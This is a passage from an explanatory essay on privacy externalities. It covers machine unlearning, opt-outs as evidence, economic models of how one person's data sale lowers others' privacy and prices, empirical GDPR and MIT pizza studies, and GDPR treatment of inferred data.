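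Unlearning can therefore do no better than the retrained model. In the example of the 10,000 residents, perfectly unlearning Ruth's record would move the estimated smoking rate from 30% to 29.993%, and her insurer would keep applying almost exactly the same pattern to her. If the model was trained with differential privacy at a small ε, it was already nearly the same as a model trained without her record, so unlearning would remove almost nothing.

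Unlearning helps more when a model has memorised something specific. A language model that saw Ruth's phone number on only one web page may be able to repeat it, but a model retrained without that page could not. The same applies to any fact about her that appears in only one place. If her sister's blog also mentions the fact, removing Ruth's page isn't enough.

Over 80% of 23andMe's customers agreed to let researchers use their data, according to testimony at the hearing, and the company has published 293 papers since 2010. A customer who withdraws consent can stay out of later studies, but the findings in those papers still apply to that customer.

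If a company retrains its model without Ruth's shopping history but still uses that history to make a prediction about her, its estimate will hardly change, so it also has to stop using the history for predictions.

### Refusal as evidence

Opting out can itself reveal information about a person. Suppose that 10% of a health app's users have a certain illness, and that 60% of them opt out of sharing their data, compared with 20% of the other users. Among 1,000 users, 60 with the illness and 180 without it opt out. The estimated chance that a user has the illness therefore rises from 10% to 60/240, or 25%, if they opt out, and falls to 40/760, or about 5%, if they keep sharing.

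The app's owner can work this out without knowing the 60% and 20% figures. It can look up the illness's overall rate, count the opt-outs, and measure the rate among people who still share. If 10 in every 100 users have the illness and only 4 of them are among the 76 who share, then the other 6 must be among the 24 who opted out. The same subtraction lets a company correct a pattern that selective withdrawal has distorted. The result is wrong if the overall rate comes from a population that differs from the app's users.

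How much a refusal reveals depends on the gap in opt-out rates between people with and without the illness. The rates here are invented. If people opt out for reasons unrelated to the illness, the rates are equal and the estimate stays at 10%.

People who refuse to share their data are much better protected when sharing is off by default. Suppose the app shares nobody's data unless they ask it to, and 95% of users never ask. Even if every user with the illness is in that group, they make up only 10 of every 95 people in it, so the estimate can't rise above 10.5%. Likewise, after GEDmatch's 2019 change left about 95% of profiles closed to the police, a closed profile was no reason to suspect its owner of hiding something.

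### Whether the inference is a violation

Some of the people who developed differential privacy deny that a prediction from general patterns violates anyone's privacy. They said so most clearly in a dispute over the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. They found that the Census Bureau's new, differentially private data gave predictions about as accurate as the 2010 data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

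Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system had worked as intended. They give the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Doctors know from studies done before he was born that he has a raised risk of cancer, and those studies can't have violated his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack", they write. They add that the prediction about a voter isn't really about that individual, because it changes if the person moves house or takes another surname.

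*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar case with an even simpler method, which is to guess that every resident of a census block belongs to its majority race. Census data is supposed to reveal a block's majority race, so the note calls the guess a "simple inference non-attack".

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the more general principle that someone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

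Mühlhoff argues that people need what he calls predictive privacy. *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* says this privacy is violated when someone uses the data of many others, anonymous or not, to predict sensitive information about a person or group "against their will or without their knowledge". Companies predict health, sexual orientation and purchasing power, among other things, in this way, according to *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023). He calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists", and suspects that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models alive as people worry more about privacy.

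Bun and colleagues seem to be right about the studies themselves. The researchers who linked smoking to cancer learned nothing from Mr. S. The census result that Bun and colleagues were answering also counts against Mühlhoff. If the older data predicts race just as well, giving up differential privacy would protect no one from the prediction and would expose the people who had answered the census. The suspicion about industry's motives may be correct, but it doesn't show that differential privacy causes the harm.

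Their argument is weaker on how the pattern is then used. An insurer that raises Mr. S's premium has to know that he smokes and decide to use the pattern against him, and he can object to either without objecting to science. Mainz's principle depends heavily on the word "legitimately". Suppose an app has permission to read the calendar of Ruth's sister. Whether the app may conclude that Ruth has cancer depends on whether her sister's permission was enough to make the information legitimate where Ruth is concerned, and the principle leaves that open.

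Mühlhoff's definition has the opposite fault, since it covers too much. A doctor who suspects diabetes from a new patient's age and weight has predicted sensitive information from other people's data, before the patient knows anything about it. Few patients would call that a violation, but they would probably feel differently if an employer did the same. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

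The doctor's prediction differs from the employer's in its purpose, and neither Ruth's consent nor anyone else's settles whether that purpose is acceptable. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw a comparison with medical research, where a review board judges whether a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form. Companies that make predictions about people usually face no such review, so once enough customers have clicked "agree", nobody else has to ask whether an insurer should be estimating Ruth's illnesses.

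## Why data sells too cheaply when it reveals other people

Making companies pay for personal data can fail to protect people whom someone else's data reveals. Payment could have an advantage over a consent form, since people who cared more about privacy could hold out for more money. A company would then buy data only when it was worth more to the company than the privacy was to the seller. Economists often cite the Coase theorem here, which holds that clear ownership and free bargaining lead to an efficient outcome. Bonatti (2024) explains in *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* that this can fail for data because a sale can also reduce the privacy of people who aren't part of it. If Ruth's sister sells data that also reveals Ruth, the buyer compensates the sister for her own loss of privacy, but nobody compensates Ruth.

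In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues modelled such a market and found that a sale like the sister's also lowers the price Ruth can get for her own data. People who value their privacy highly may therefore sell their data for very little.

### What the platform pays for

Each person in the model has a type, *X*ᵢ, a number the platform would like to know, such as the person's risk of illness. The types follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which shows how much each person's type varies (σᵢ²) and how closely each pair's types are related. A person can share a signal, *S*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ + *Z*ᵢ, where *Z*ᵢ is random noise with variance 1, or share nothing.

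The platform uses the signals it has bought to guess everybody's type, including the types of people who sold nothing. Leaked information about a person is the amount by which the signals reduce the platform's mean squared error:

*I*ᵢ = σᵢ² − E[(*X*ᵢ − guess)²]

Without any data, the platform guesses the average and its mean squared error is σᵢ², so the leaked information is zero. Leaked information is like the distance from the base rate in the smoking example.

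For each unit of information leaked about person *i*, the platform gains 1 and the person loses *v*ᵢ, the value they put on privacy. A leak is worthwhile overall if *v*ᵢ is below 1 and harmful if it is above 1. The platform makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and then everyone decides at the same time.

Let *L*ᵢ be the information about a person that leaks from other people's signals when that person shares nothing. The lowest price the person will accept is

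*p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ × (σᵢ² − *L*ᵢ)² / (1 + σᵢ² − *L*ᵢ)

The term σᵢ² − *L*ᵢ is the uncertainty that remains after everyone else has sold. The fraction is the extra leakage that the person's own sharing causes. The platform pays only for this extra leakage, not for *L*ᵢ, because the person suffers that loss even without selling. The price therefore falls as other people reveal more. This depends on submodularity, which means that the more others have revealed about someone, the less that person's own data adds.

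### Two sisters and one buyer

Suppose a platform offers to buy data from both Ruth and her sister. Their types each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. That is higher than it would be for real sisters on most traits, but it makes the effect easy to see.

If only the sister sells, the platform learns 0.5 about her and 0.9²/2 = 0.405 about Ruth. If Ruth sells too, it learns 0.627 about each of them. Ruth's sale therefore adds only 0.222 to what it learns about her, and she will accept 0.222*v* for data that would have cost the platform 0.5*v* if her sister had not sold. The same is true of her sister.

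Suppose both value privacy at 1.5, so that any leak does more harm than good. If their types were unrelated, each would ask for 0.75, more than the 0.5 the platform would gain from each, so there would be no sale. With a correlation of 0.9, the platform can pay each of them 0.333 and gain 1.254 in total, for a profit of 0.59. Buying from both costs less (0.67) than buying from one (0.75).

Each sister loses 1.5 × 0.627 = 0.94 in privacy and receives 0.333, so she ends up 0.61 worse off. Total welfare is the platform's profit minus the sisters' net losses, or about −0.63. Yet neither sister can do better by refusing alone, because she would lose the payment and still lose 1.5 × 0.405 = 0.61 in privacy from the other's data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about rules that require consent only for collection.

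The price also misleads anyone who uses it to measure how much people care about privacy. An economist who saw Ruth sell for 0.333 and knew that her data alone would reveal 0.5 would conclude that she values privacy at 0.67. That is below 1, so the sale would look efficient, but she actually values privacy at 1.5.

At these prices, both sisters refusing to sell is also a stable outcome. A sister who sold alone would lose 0.75 and receive only 0.333, so each does better to refuse as long as the other does. Each would then be 0.61 better off than if both sold. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this outcome out by assumption. In their Stackelberg equilibrium, the platform moves first, and if its prices allow several stable outcomes, they assume the one it prefers occurs.

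This assumption favours the platform, but the sisters would lose even without it. The platform could offer one sister slightly more than 0.75, which she would accept whatever Ruth did, and then Ruth would accept slightly more than 0.333. The platform would still make a profit of about 0.17, and total welfare would still be −0.63. Promising each other to refuse would protect the sisters only if neither could break the promise. The assumption matters more when people value privacy more. The platform keeps buying until *v* reaches about 2.8 with the assumption, compared with about 1.8 without it.

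Larger groups lower the price further. The table gives the price of one person's data as a multiple of *v*, assuming that everyone's type has a variance of 1 and every pair has the same correlation.

| Others who sell | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Very many | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

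The price gets close to zero only when people are very alike. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of other sellers lowers it by less than a third.

### When closing the market raises welfare

In the model, everyone who values privacy at 1 or less always sells. The platform gains at least as much as these people lose, and their data also tells it about others. Whether the market works well depends on the people who value privacy above 1:

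- If their types are unrelated to anyone else's, the market is efficient. The platform buys only from people with low values, and their data reveals nothing about the rest.
- If one of them is correlated with someone who sells, and cares enough about privacy, the market is inefficient. That person either refuses and is exposed anyway, or gives up and sells.
- If they are correlated only with each other, the market is inefficient when their values are not too far above 1. The platform can then get some of them to sell by making refusal pointless, as it did with the sisters.

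Inefficient here means worse than an ideal in which exactly the right people sell. Closing the market altogether would sometimes be an improvement too, since nobody would sell and welfare would be zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing it helps whenever

Σ (*v*ᵢ − 1) × *I*ᵢ(low-value people sell) > Σ (1 − *v*ᵢ) × *I*ᵢ(everybody sells)

The left sum is the smallest loss that people who value privacy above 1 can suffer, and the right sum is the largest possible gain from everyone else's data.

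One of their examples has two communities of ten people, with a variance of 1 for everyone and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same community. People in the first community value privacy at 0.9. If people in the second value it at 3 and the correlation between the communities is 0.1, the first community's sales leak about 0.04 about each person in the second, or 4% of the total uncertainty. Over ten people, the loss is at least 0.82, while the gains from the first community's data are at most 0.51. Closing this market would raise welfare even though the platform's predictions about the second community are very poor.

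That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a 4% reduction in the platform's uncertainty does 4% of the harm of complete exposure. Someone might reasonably not mind at all if a company's guess about them improved from useless to nearly useless, in which case the market would do no harm here.

Closing the market also blocks useful sales. A tax on each sale could avoid this if each person had their own rate, high for people whose data exposes others who mind and zero for everyone else. But to set those rates, the tax authority would have to know how much each person values privacy and how closely people's data is related. A uniform tax requires less information, but it can stop harmless sales along with harmful ones.

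### Why a rival platform doesn't cure the problem

Competition normally helps sellers, because buyers bid against each other. It can also split people whose data reveals each other across platforms, which can help or harm. Malekian, Acemoglu and colleagues (2023) give examples of both in slides for *Too Much Data*. They assume that each person joins only one platform and that a service's value doesn't depend on how many people use it.

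Suppose first that Ruth values privacy at 4 and her sister values it at 0.5. A single platform buys data only from the sister but still learns 0.405 about Ruth, and total welfare is about −0.97. With two platforms, the sisters join different ones, the sister's data never reaches Ruth's platform, and total welfare rises to 0.25.

If both users value privacy at 0.5, a single platform buys data from both and welfare is 0.627. With two platforms, the users still join different ones, because each is better off where the other's data can't expose her. Each platform then learns only 0.5 about its one user, and welfare falls to 0.5 because competition has removed a leak that was useful overall.

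Real social networks are worth more when more people use them, and the full model includes this. The best outcome is then for everyone to join the same platform and withhold any data that would expose others who mind. But a rival can undo this outcome by attracting some of the people who care little about privacy and buying their data. If the advantage of being on the same platform is large enough, the rival can't lure them away and the best outcome can survive, although bad outcomes remain possible.

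Competition would probably protect Ruth less in practice than in the slides. People use several services at once, so her sister's contacts may be on all of them. The model also assumes that the service is worth more to each person than the greatest possible loss of privacy, so everyone joins one of the two platforms. This leaves out people who, like Ruth, stay away from both.

### A mediator that removes what data reveals about others

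Acemoglu and colleagues propose that people send their data to a mediator instead of to the platform. The mediator transforms the data so that each seller's transformed signal is uncorrelated with everyone else's type. In the model, it does this by multiplying the list of signals by the inverse of the covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹. The platform gets only the transformed signals of people who agreed to sell.

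If the sister sells and Ruth refuses, the mediator subtracts 0.9 times Ruth's signal from the sister's, multiplies the result by a constant, and sends it to the platform. The subtraction exactly cancels the correlation with Ruth's type, so the platform learns nothing about her. The mediator can't do this with the sister's data alone, because any data that reveals information about the sister's type also reveals information about Ruth's. To be protected from inference, Ruth would have to give the mediator the data she wanted to withhold.

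Acemoglu and colleagues' claim that the platform would still learn as much about the sister as before (0.5) can't be right when Ruth refuses to sell. The sisters' types have 81% of their variance in common, so data that reveals nothing about Ruth can reduce the uncertainty about her sister by at most 0.19, whatever method the mediator uses. With the proposed formula, the leakage is only 0.018, because the subtraction removes most of the information and adds the noise from Ruth's signal. The formula preserves all the information only if both sell, since the platform can then reverse the transformation.

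The mediator still guarantees that the market never does more harm than good, because people who refuse lose nothing and the platform has to pay each seller for their entire loss. But a market with a mediator can do worse than one without. Suppose Ruth values privacy at 1.75 and her sister values it at 0.1. Without a mediator, only the sister sells, and total welfare is 0.146. With one, the platform buys from both, and total welfare falls to 0.094. Ruth is much better off with the mediator, though, because she breaks even instead of losing 0.71.

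According to a footnote to the proposal, the mediator must be "fully reliable and trusted", a constraint the paper does not address. Ruth would have to trust it not to sell her raw data, lose it to hackers or pass it to a new owner after a bankruptcy. The platform would have to trust that the transformed signals are genuine, since it couldn't check them against the originals. The platform would also have to receive no personal data by any other route. The model's personal data includes search and purchase histories, which a platform normally records itself, so the mediator would have to stand between people and the services they use.

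Letting the platform act as its own mediator looks unpromising. In *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?*, Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues (2023) modelled platforms that choose what protection to offer. The platforms had an incentive to pick designs that left users worse off, even though the model assumed that they would keep their promises. For example, a platform could refuse to use anyone's data for a shared benefit, such as medical knowledge, unless everybody took part.

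The mediator also needs to know the correlations. In their slides for *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2021) claim that it needs to know neither how much people value privacy nor the exact correlation structure. They are right about privacy values, because people reveal what matters by deciding whether to sell. The claim about correlations seems inconsistent with a formula that uses Σ, although an approximate figure would still help. If the mediator believed that the sisters' correlation was 0.5 instead of 0.9, the leakage about Ruth would be 0.10, compared with 0.405 without a mediator.

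For a whole population, the mediator would need an estimate for every pair of people or, in a simpler version that Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest, every pair of groups. *Privacy of Dependent Users Against Statistical Matching* (2018), which studies a similar technique for hiding people in anonymised data, concludes that removing every correlation usually makes the data much less useful. It suggests applying the technique only to the closest ties, such as spouses and close friends, which would help with Ruth's sister but not with the strangers who resemble Ruth.

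Acemoglu and colleagues also mention a simpler rule, which would let each person decide whether a company may use other people's data in the advertisements and services that person receives. Ruth would then refuse the use of data rather than its collection. No mediator would need her records, but she would have to rely on the company's promise to comply.

### Testing the assumptions

The basic model assumes that the platform and its users know all the correlations. In an extension, they know only how likely different correlations are when they make their decisions, and the main results still hold if average leakage replaces exact leakage. The results also hold when the platform doesn't know how much each person values privacy.

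Neither extension covers a platform that has to learn the correlations from the data it buys. There, other people's data can make Ruth's own data more revealing, as the baby registry did for other Target customers' purchases. The first people to share data that reveals a pattern may therefore raise the value of Ruth's record, and she could ask for a higher price. Submodularity then fails, and so does the argument for falling prices. That argument is more convincing once a company has learned the pattern and uses data from relatives and friends as a substitute for the person's own.

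The model's users must also work out how much other people have already revealed about them, which few people could do. Judging by how the Priva-See participants reacted, many people underestimate even what their own phones reveal, so they would sell their data too cheaply even if nobody else's data were involved.

Bonatti notes that direct payments for data are "quite rare", but agrees that better services can compensate people. Acemoglu and colleagues count a free service as a payment. But the platform in the model offers each person the lowest price they will accept, whereas most users of a free service get roughly the same thing, and some would have accepted much less. Prices in real markets may also be low because people benefit from the data collection or don't realise how much data a company collects, as Bonatti points out. These other causes probably matter too, since weak correlations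 lower the price only moderately in the model.

Even if these doubts about the price are right, people who refuse to share their data are still harmed. If Ruth's sister gives her data away for free, the platform still learns 0.405 about Ruth.

The last assumption is that a leak never benefits the person it exposes. In the model, *v* can be zero but not negative, so Ruth can't be glad that a company has learned about her from her sister. Acemoglu and colleagues include both practical losses, such as higher prices, and a plain wish to be left alone. They also point out that the results don't change if some of the platform's gains go to users. But the model does not describe what the company does with its prediction. Bonatti argues that the effect on a consumer depends on this, so one person's data can help others if a company uses it to improve products, and harm them if the company uses it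 to steer them towards expensive ones.

*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) contrasts models like this one, in which the externality always has the same sign, with a model in which a company's disclosure of its customers' data can raise or lower the prices other people pay. If her sister's data lowers Ruth's price, Ruth benefits.

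## When data about others helps or harms, and what markets show

Whether Ruth gains or loses from her sister's data can depend on the price of an insurance policy. Suppose only one insurer serves her region, and its policy is worth 3 to some customers and 1 to the rest. At a price of 1, Ruth buys either way, and the insurer earns 1. At a price of 3, she buys only if the policy is worth 3 to her, so the insurer earns on average 3 times the probability that she values it at 3. The insurer therefore charges 3 if it puts that probability above 1/3, and 1 otherwise.

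In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, a retailer knows something about one customer, here Ruth's sister, and shares part of it with the insurer because customers will pay the retailer for a chance of cheaper insurance. The sisters are alike, so the insurer also revises its estimate for Ruth. With the paper's numbers, the data marks the sister as a big spender one time in four and otherwise makes her look slightly less like one. The table shows the effect on Ruth from two starting points.

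| | Ruth starts below 1/3 | Ruth starts above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and price without the data | 31.3%, price 1 | 35.0%, price 3 |
| If the sister looks like a big spender | 37.5%, price 3 | 41.3%, price 3 |
| If she doesn't | 29.2%, price 1 | 32.9%, price 1 |
| Ruth's average gain from the data | −0.19 | +0.49 |

A person who already gets the low price can only lose it, while a person who faces the high price can only get a discount. The two starting estimates are less than four percentage points apart, so Ruth would have trouble telling which one applied to her.

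According to the paper, sharing does the most harm to people whom the data only just moves over the threshold. Harm here means the combined loss, which is the customer's loss minus the insurer's extra profit. If the sister's data moved the estimate for Ruth twice as far, the combined loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.14, but Ruth's own loss would rise from 0.19 to 0.22.

The proposed remedy would give Ruth a legal right to veto the use of her sister's record in setting her price. In the model, she vetoes the data exactly when it would hurt her, so a veto does better than either a ban or free use. But this works only if she knows how the insurer would price her without the data. The insurer must also learn nothing new from the veto, which the model ensures by assuming that the insurer already knows everything her decision depends on. A real insurer might well learn something from a refusal.

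The effect also depends on market power. If two identical insurers compete on price, the price falls to cost whatever they believe about Ruth, so her sister's data can't change it. In the example, a rival selling the same policy for 2.67 or less would protect her discount.

### When other people's data is useful to Ruth

Other people's data can also teach Ruth something about what she wants, as product reviews do. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that buys data from consumers, sells it to a company that sets prices, and passes it back to all the consumers, including any who refused to sell. If *G* is the share of the variation in people's willingness to pay that a set of data explains, the effect of everyone else's sharing on Ruth is

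½ (*G*(everyone) − *G*(Ruth)) − ⅜ *G*(everyone but Ruth)

The first part is her gain from choosing better, and the second is her loss from prices that track what she would pay.

Suppose a new gadget is worth the same to everybody, but nobody is sure how much. With many customers, their combined data explains nearly all of the variation in its value, even without Ruth's. If her own impression explains 10% of the variation, she gains slightly (0.45 − 0.375 = 0.075). If it explains 60%, she loses (0.20 − 0.375 = −0.175). She breaks even at 25%, so other people's data mostly harms customers who already have a good idea of what a product is worth to them.

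The result is different if people have unrelated needs but share the same mistake. Suppose everyone exaggerates the side effects of a therapy to the same degree. Ruth can use other patients' data to correct her exaggeration, but the seller can't use it to learn whether she needs the therapy. Their data therefore always benefits her. Yet the intermediary can't make money from this data, because nobody else's data can replace Ruth's and the intermediary would have to pay her in full. The market then collects too little data.

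As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the intermediary pays each person only for what that person's data adds. The payment is ⅜ of the difference between *G* with everyone's data and *G* without theirs. The next table shows the payments when people know their own tastes exactly and tastes are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two people.

| People | Anonymous data: each gets | All together | Identified data: each gets | All together |
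|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 75 |

Anonymous data shows only overall demand, which one person out of 1,000 hardly affects. The intermediary therefore pays only 0.15 in total for 1,000 people's records, less than it would pay for two people's, and can sell them for about 200. Identified data stays expensive because only Ruth's own record shows how her taste differs from everyone else's.

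The intermediary in the model therefore chooses anonymous data without any law requiring it. Bergemann and colleagues note that the research firm Nielsen sells its household data as averages for local markets, which fits the prediction but has other possible explanations. Anonymity keeps people who sell their data from being charged personal prices. It doesn't protect someone who refuses to sell, because the company predicts that person's taste from the others' data and sets the same price whether or not it knows the others' names.

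### Why informed people still agree

Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, ask whether people would stop consenting if they fully understood what they were agreeing to. They set aside the problem of unread privacy notices by assuming that everyone knows all the consequences. They also model the leak more simply than Acemoglu and colleagues, who derive it from correlations. Choi and colleagues assume that for some kinds of data a non-user suffers a fixed fraction of a user's privacy loss.

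Suppose a platform wants its users' payment records. A user who shares them loses privacy worth 10 to her, and a user who refuses while everyone else shares still loses 7. Sharing adds only 3 to her loss, so a discount of 3 is enough to persuade her. If everyone accepts, each user loses 10 and gets 3, whereas nobody would have lost anything if all had refused. The platform can also raise its price by 3 beforehand, so that the discount only restores the old price.

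Requiring the platform to ask first changes nothing, since everyone says yes. Choi and colleagues then consider banning the discount, which they think the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) roughly does by forbidding worse service for people who refuse. Under such a ban, if sharing improves the service by an amount worth 2 to the user, she refuses, because 2 is less than 3. If the improvement is worth 4, she agrees, and everyone loses 10 to gain 4. For data that exposes others strongly and adds little to the service, Choi and colleagues suggest banning collection outright.

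Their platform also collects more of the data that exposes non-users than of the data that doesn't, because the worse off people are if they refuse, the more it can charge them to join. A planner who counted everyone's losses would do the opposite. In an extension of the model, small websites that would gain nothing from collecting data alone start collecting it once brokers offer to buy and combine it.

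### Data that replaces and data that completes

Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, drops the assumption that collection is harmful and compares two extremes. In one, the company learns just as much if any one person's data is missing. In the other, it learns nothing unless it has everybody's. For example, a platform can't tell whether a buyer will like a seller's product unless it knows both the buyer's taste and the product's features.

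Suppose two people hold data worth 20 to a company, and each loses or gains 5 if the company learns what the data shows.

| | Either person's data is enough | The company needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Each loses 5 | The price is 0. Each ends up at −5 and the company at 20 | The company pays each 5. Both end up at 0 and the company at 10 |
| Each gains 5 | The price is 0. Each ends up at 5 and the company at 20 | Each pays the company 5. Both end up at 0 and the company at 30 |

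When Ruth's data adds nothing to her sister's, she has no bargaining power, so the company can collect it without compensating her for any harm. But the company can't charge her for any benefit of the collection either, because she would get that benefit from her sister's data anyway.

Real data falls between these extremes and can move from one to the other. Target's registry entries and purchase records, for example, were closer to the second extreme until the company learned the pattern. In Ichihashi's model, the company can also choose which data to buy from whom. It picks the combination that suits it best, and no consumer ends up better off than if the company had collected nothing.

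### When refusing is the free ride

Inferences from many people's records barely change when one person withholds theirs, so a single refusal neither protects that person nor harms research. Suppose a drug doubles the yearly risk of a rare heart problem from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. In 20,000 patients' records, researchers would find about 40 cases instead of the 20 expected if the drug were safe, far more than chance would normally produce. If Ruth withholds her record, they still find the problem and her doctor still warns her, so she benefits without giving up any privacy.

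If 95% of patients did the same, 1,000 records would remain. The researchers would expect one case and find about two, a difference too small to show that the drug causes harm, so everybody would keep taking it. Fraud detection also relies on other people's data. A bank learns from its customers' transactions how stolen cards are used, and it can apply that pattern to protect Ruth's card even if it never trained on her spending.

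In these models, data about others does not always cause harm. Choi and colleagues briefly consider data that benefits non-users and find that, in that case, the platform no longer collects too much. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) start from the fact that any number of companies can use the same data at once. They conclude that society may gain a great deal when companies share data, but that companies may hoard it because they fear competitors. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure the gains in medicine or fraud detection.

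Jones and Tonetti would give consumers property rights over their data, so that people weigh their own privacy against the money from selling to every interested buyer. That suits data that reveals little about anyone else. If Ruth's sister sold her DNA data, however, she would weigh her own privacy, but the sale would also reveal information about Ruth.

For drug safety, a collective rule might reasonably require more data sharing than individuals would choose. For example, it could require hospitals to contribute records to safety research and forbid insurers to use those records.

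### What opt-outs did to the people who stayed

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and let economists see what happens when many people opt out at once. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used data from a company that works with online travel agencies in many countries. The company uses cookies to recognise returning visitors, predicts whether each one will buy, and shows advertisements for other agencies to those who probably won't. Aridor and colleagues compared changes in major European countries with changes in countries where the law did not apply.

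The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5%, so a substantial number of people used the right to refuse. The remaining visitors were 8% more "trackable", meaning a larger share of them appeared in the data again later.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 visitors to a website, 900 keep their cookies, and half of those return. The other 100 delete their cookies after every visit and come twice each, so the website counts them as 200 different people who never return. It therefore records 450 returning visitors out of 1,100, or 41%. If the 100 click "reject" instead, they disappear from the data, and the measured return rate rises to 50%.

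None of the 900 became easier to track. The average can rise by 8% just because people who were hard to track have left the group. If all the missing cookies had been throwaway ones, the average would have risen by about 14%, so the law probably also hid some people whom websites had been able to recognise.

Advertisers' bids give the clearest sign of an effect on the people who stayed. Clicks and revenue dropped at once, but over time advertisers bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant. Aridor and colleagues think bids rose mainly because advertisers could now connect a purchase with an earlier click, which they couldn't do when a person's cookies kept changing. The people who stayed may gain from better targeting, or lose if companies use the same information to raise prices, but the study measured neither.

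The company did not get significantly worse at telling buyers from non-buyers. That fits the argument that removing any one person's record barely affects a model, though the finding concerns predictions about the people who stayed.

Aridor and colleagues describe their study as the first to identify a privacy externality empirically. This externality differs from the kind that affects Ruth because the people who refuse to share data affect those who share it. Some websites broke the law, and publicity around the law may have changed people's behaviour, so the figures reflect all of these effects, not the effect of a consent button alone.

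### Friends' addresses for a pizza

The models assume that people who share data don't consider how this harms others. The most direct evidence is in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017). In 2014 a student club at MIT offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The sign-up form asked for the email addresses of five friends. A randomly chosen half of the students also got a second question, which promised a free pizza to share if they named three friends.

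Among the 1,543 students who answered both questions, 5% of those not offered pizza protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses, compared with 2.5% of those offered it. Students who said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the pizza much as the others did.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), where Athey teaches, accurately reported that an "overwhelming majority" of the students chose pizza, but about 95% had already given at least one valid address without it. The offer halved the small group who refused. The low refusal rate without pizza is the more important result, especially since 60% of consumers in a survey that Athey and colleagues cite said they would never feel comfortable sharing their contacts.

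The disclosure probably did the friends little harm. The researchers checked the email addresses against MIT's online directory, so the new information was mainly who was friends with whom. The club also promised to send students their friends' Bitcoin addresses in return for answering the first question. Students might have been more careful about sharing a friend's medical diagnosis.

Athey and colleagues note that their results support two opposite views. People may need protection from their own choices, or they may care less about privacy than they tell surveys. The second view can't justify handing over a friend's address, since a student's choice shows only what that student cares about. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, also reports that more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't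 stop students from going against their stated preferences.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that data externalities help explain why people in experiments like this one give up data for so little. The experiment gives that idea little support, because students would have to think that others had already revealed the same friendships, and nobody asked them whether they did. A simpler explanation is that naming a few friends seemed harmless.

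### The predictions still without a test

These two studies support some of the models' assumptions. Many people opt out when a law makes it easy, a company can lose an eighth of its cookies and still predict about as well, and people readily pass on their friends' details. Neither study tests the central claim about prices, that Ruth would accept less for her data because her sister had already sold hers. The claims that informed people consent because others have exposed them, and that a relative's data moves a refuser across a pricing threshold, also rest on theory here, as does the size of any benefit to people who refuse.

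The travel data can't settle these questions, because people who opt out drop out of it. The pizza experiment recorded what students gave away but did not follow the friends they named. A direct test would have to observe both the people who share data and the people it could affect. Researchers could pay for data in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then compare the prices that insurers quote to people who refused to share their data in each group of towns. They could also ask those people how much they would accept for their data, and see whether that amount falls as more of their neighbours sell.

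## What the law gives a person whose data came from others

If an insurer uses her sister's data to set Ruth's price, Ruth may have rights against the insurer even though she never dealt with whoever collected the data. Her rights depend on where she lives. In Ireland, for example, the GDPR applies.

### Whether a guess about Ruth is her data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, regardless of who supplied it or whether it is true. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An estimate that Ruth has a 60% chance of smoking easily meets that test. But a 2014 ruling held that the legal analysis in an immigration file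 was not the applicant's personal data. A company might use that ruling to withhold its reasoning about Ruth, but it would struggle to withhold its conclusion.

The company therefore needs a legal ground for holding the estimate. Consent is one of six grounds, and Ruth's sister can't consent for her. Companies more often rely on "legitimate interests", which lets them use data without asking unless the person's own interests outweigh theirs. The GDPR mostly doesn't cover the sister, because it exempts purely personal and household activity, so Ruth's claim is against the company.

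The GDPR protects some facts more strictly, forbidding companies to process data that reveals religion, politics, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Legitimate interests is not an exception. A person whose religion or health is deduced from other people's data gets this protection only if the deduction counts as such data.

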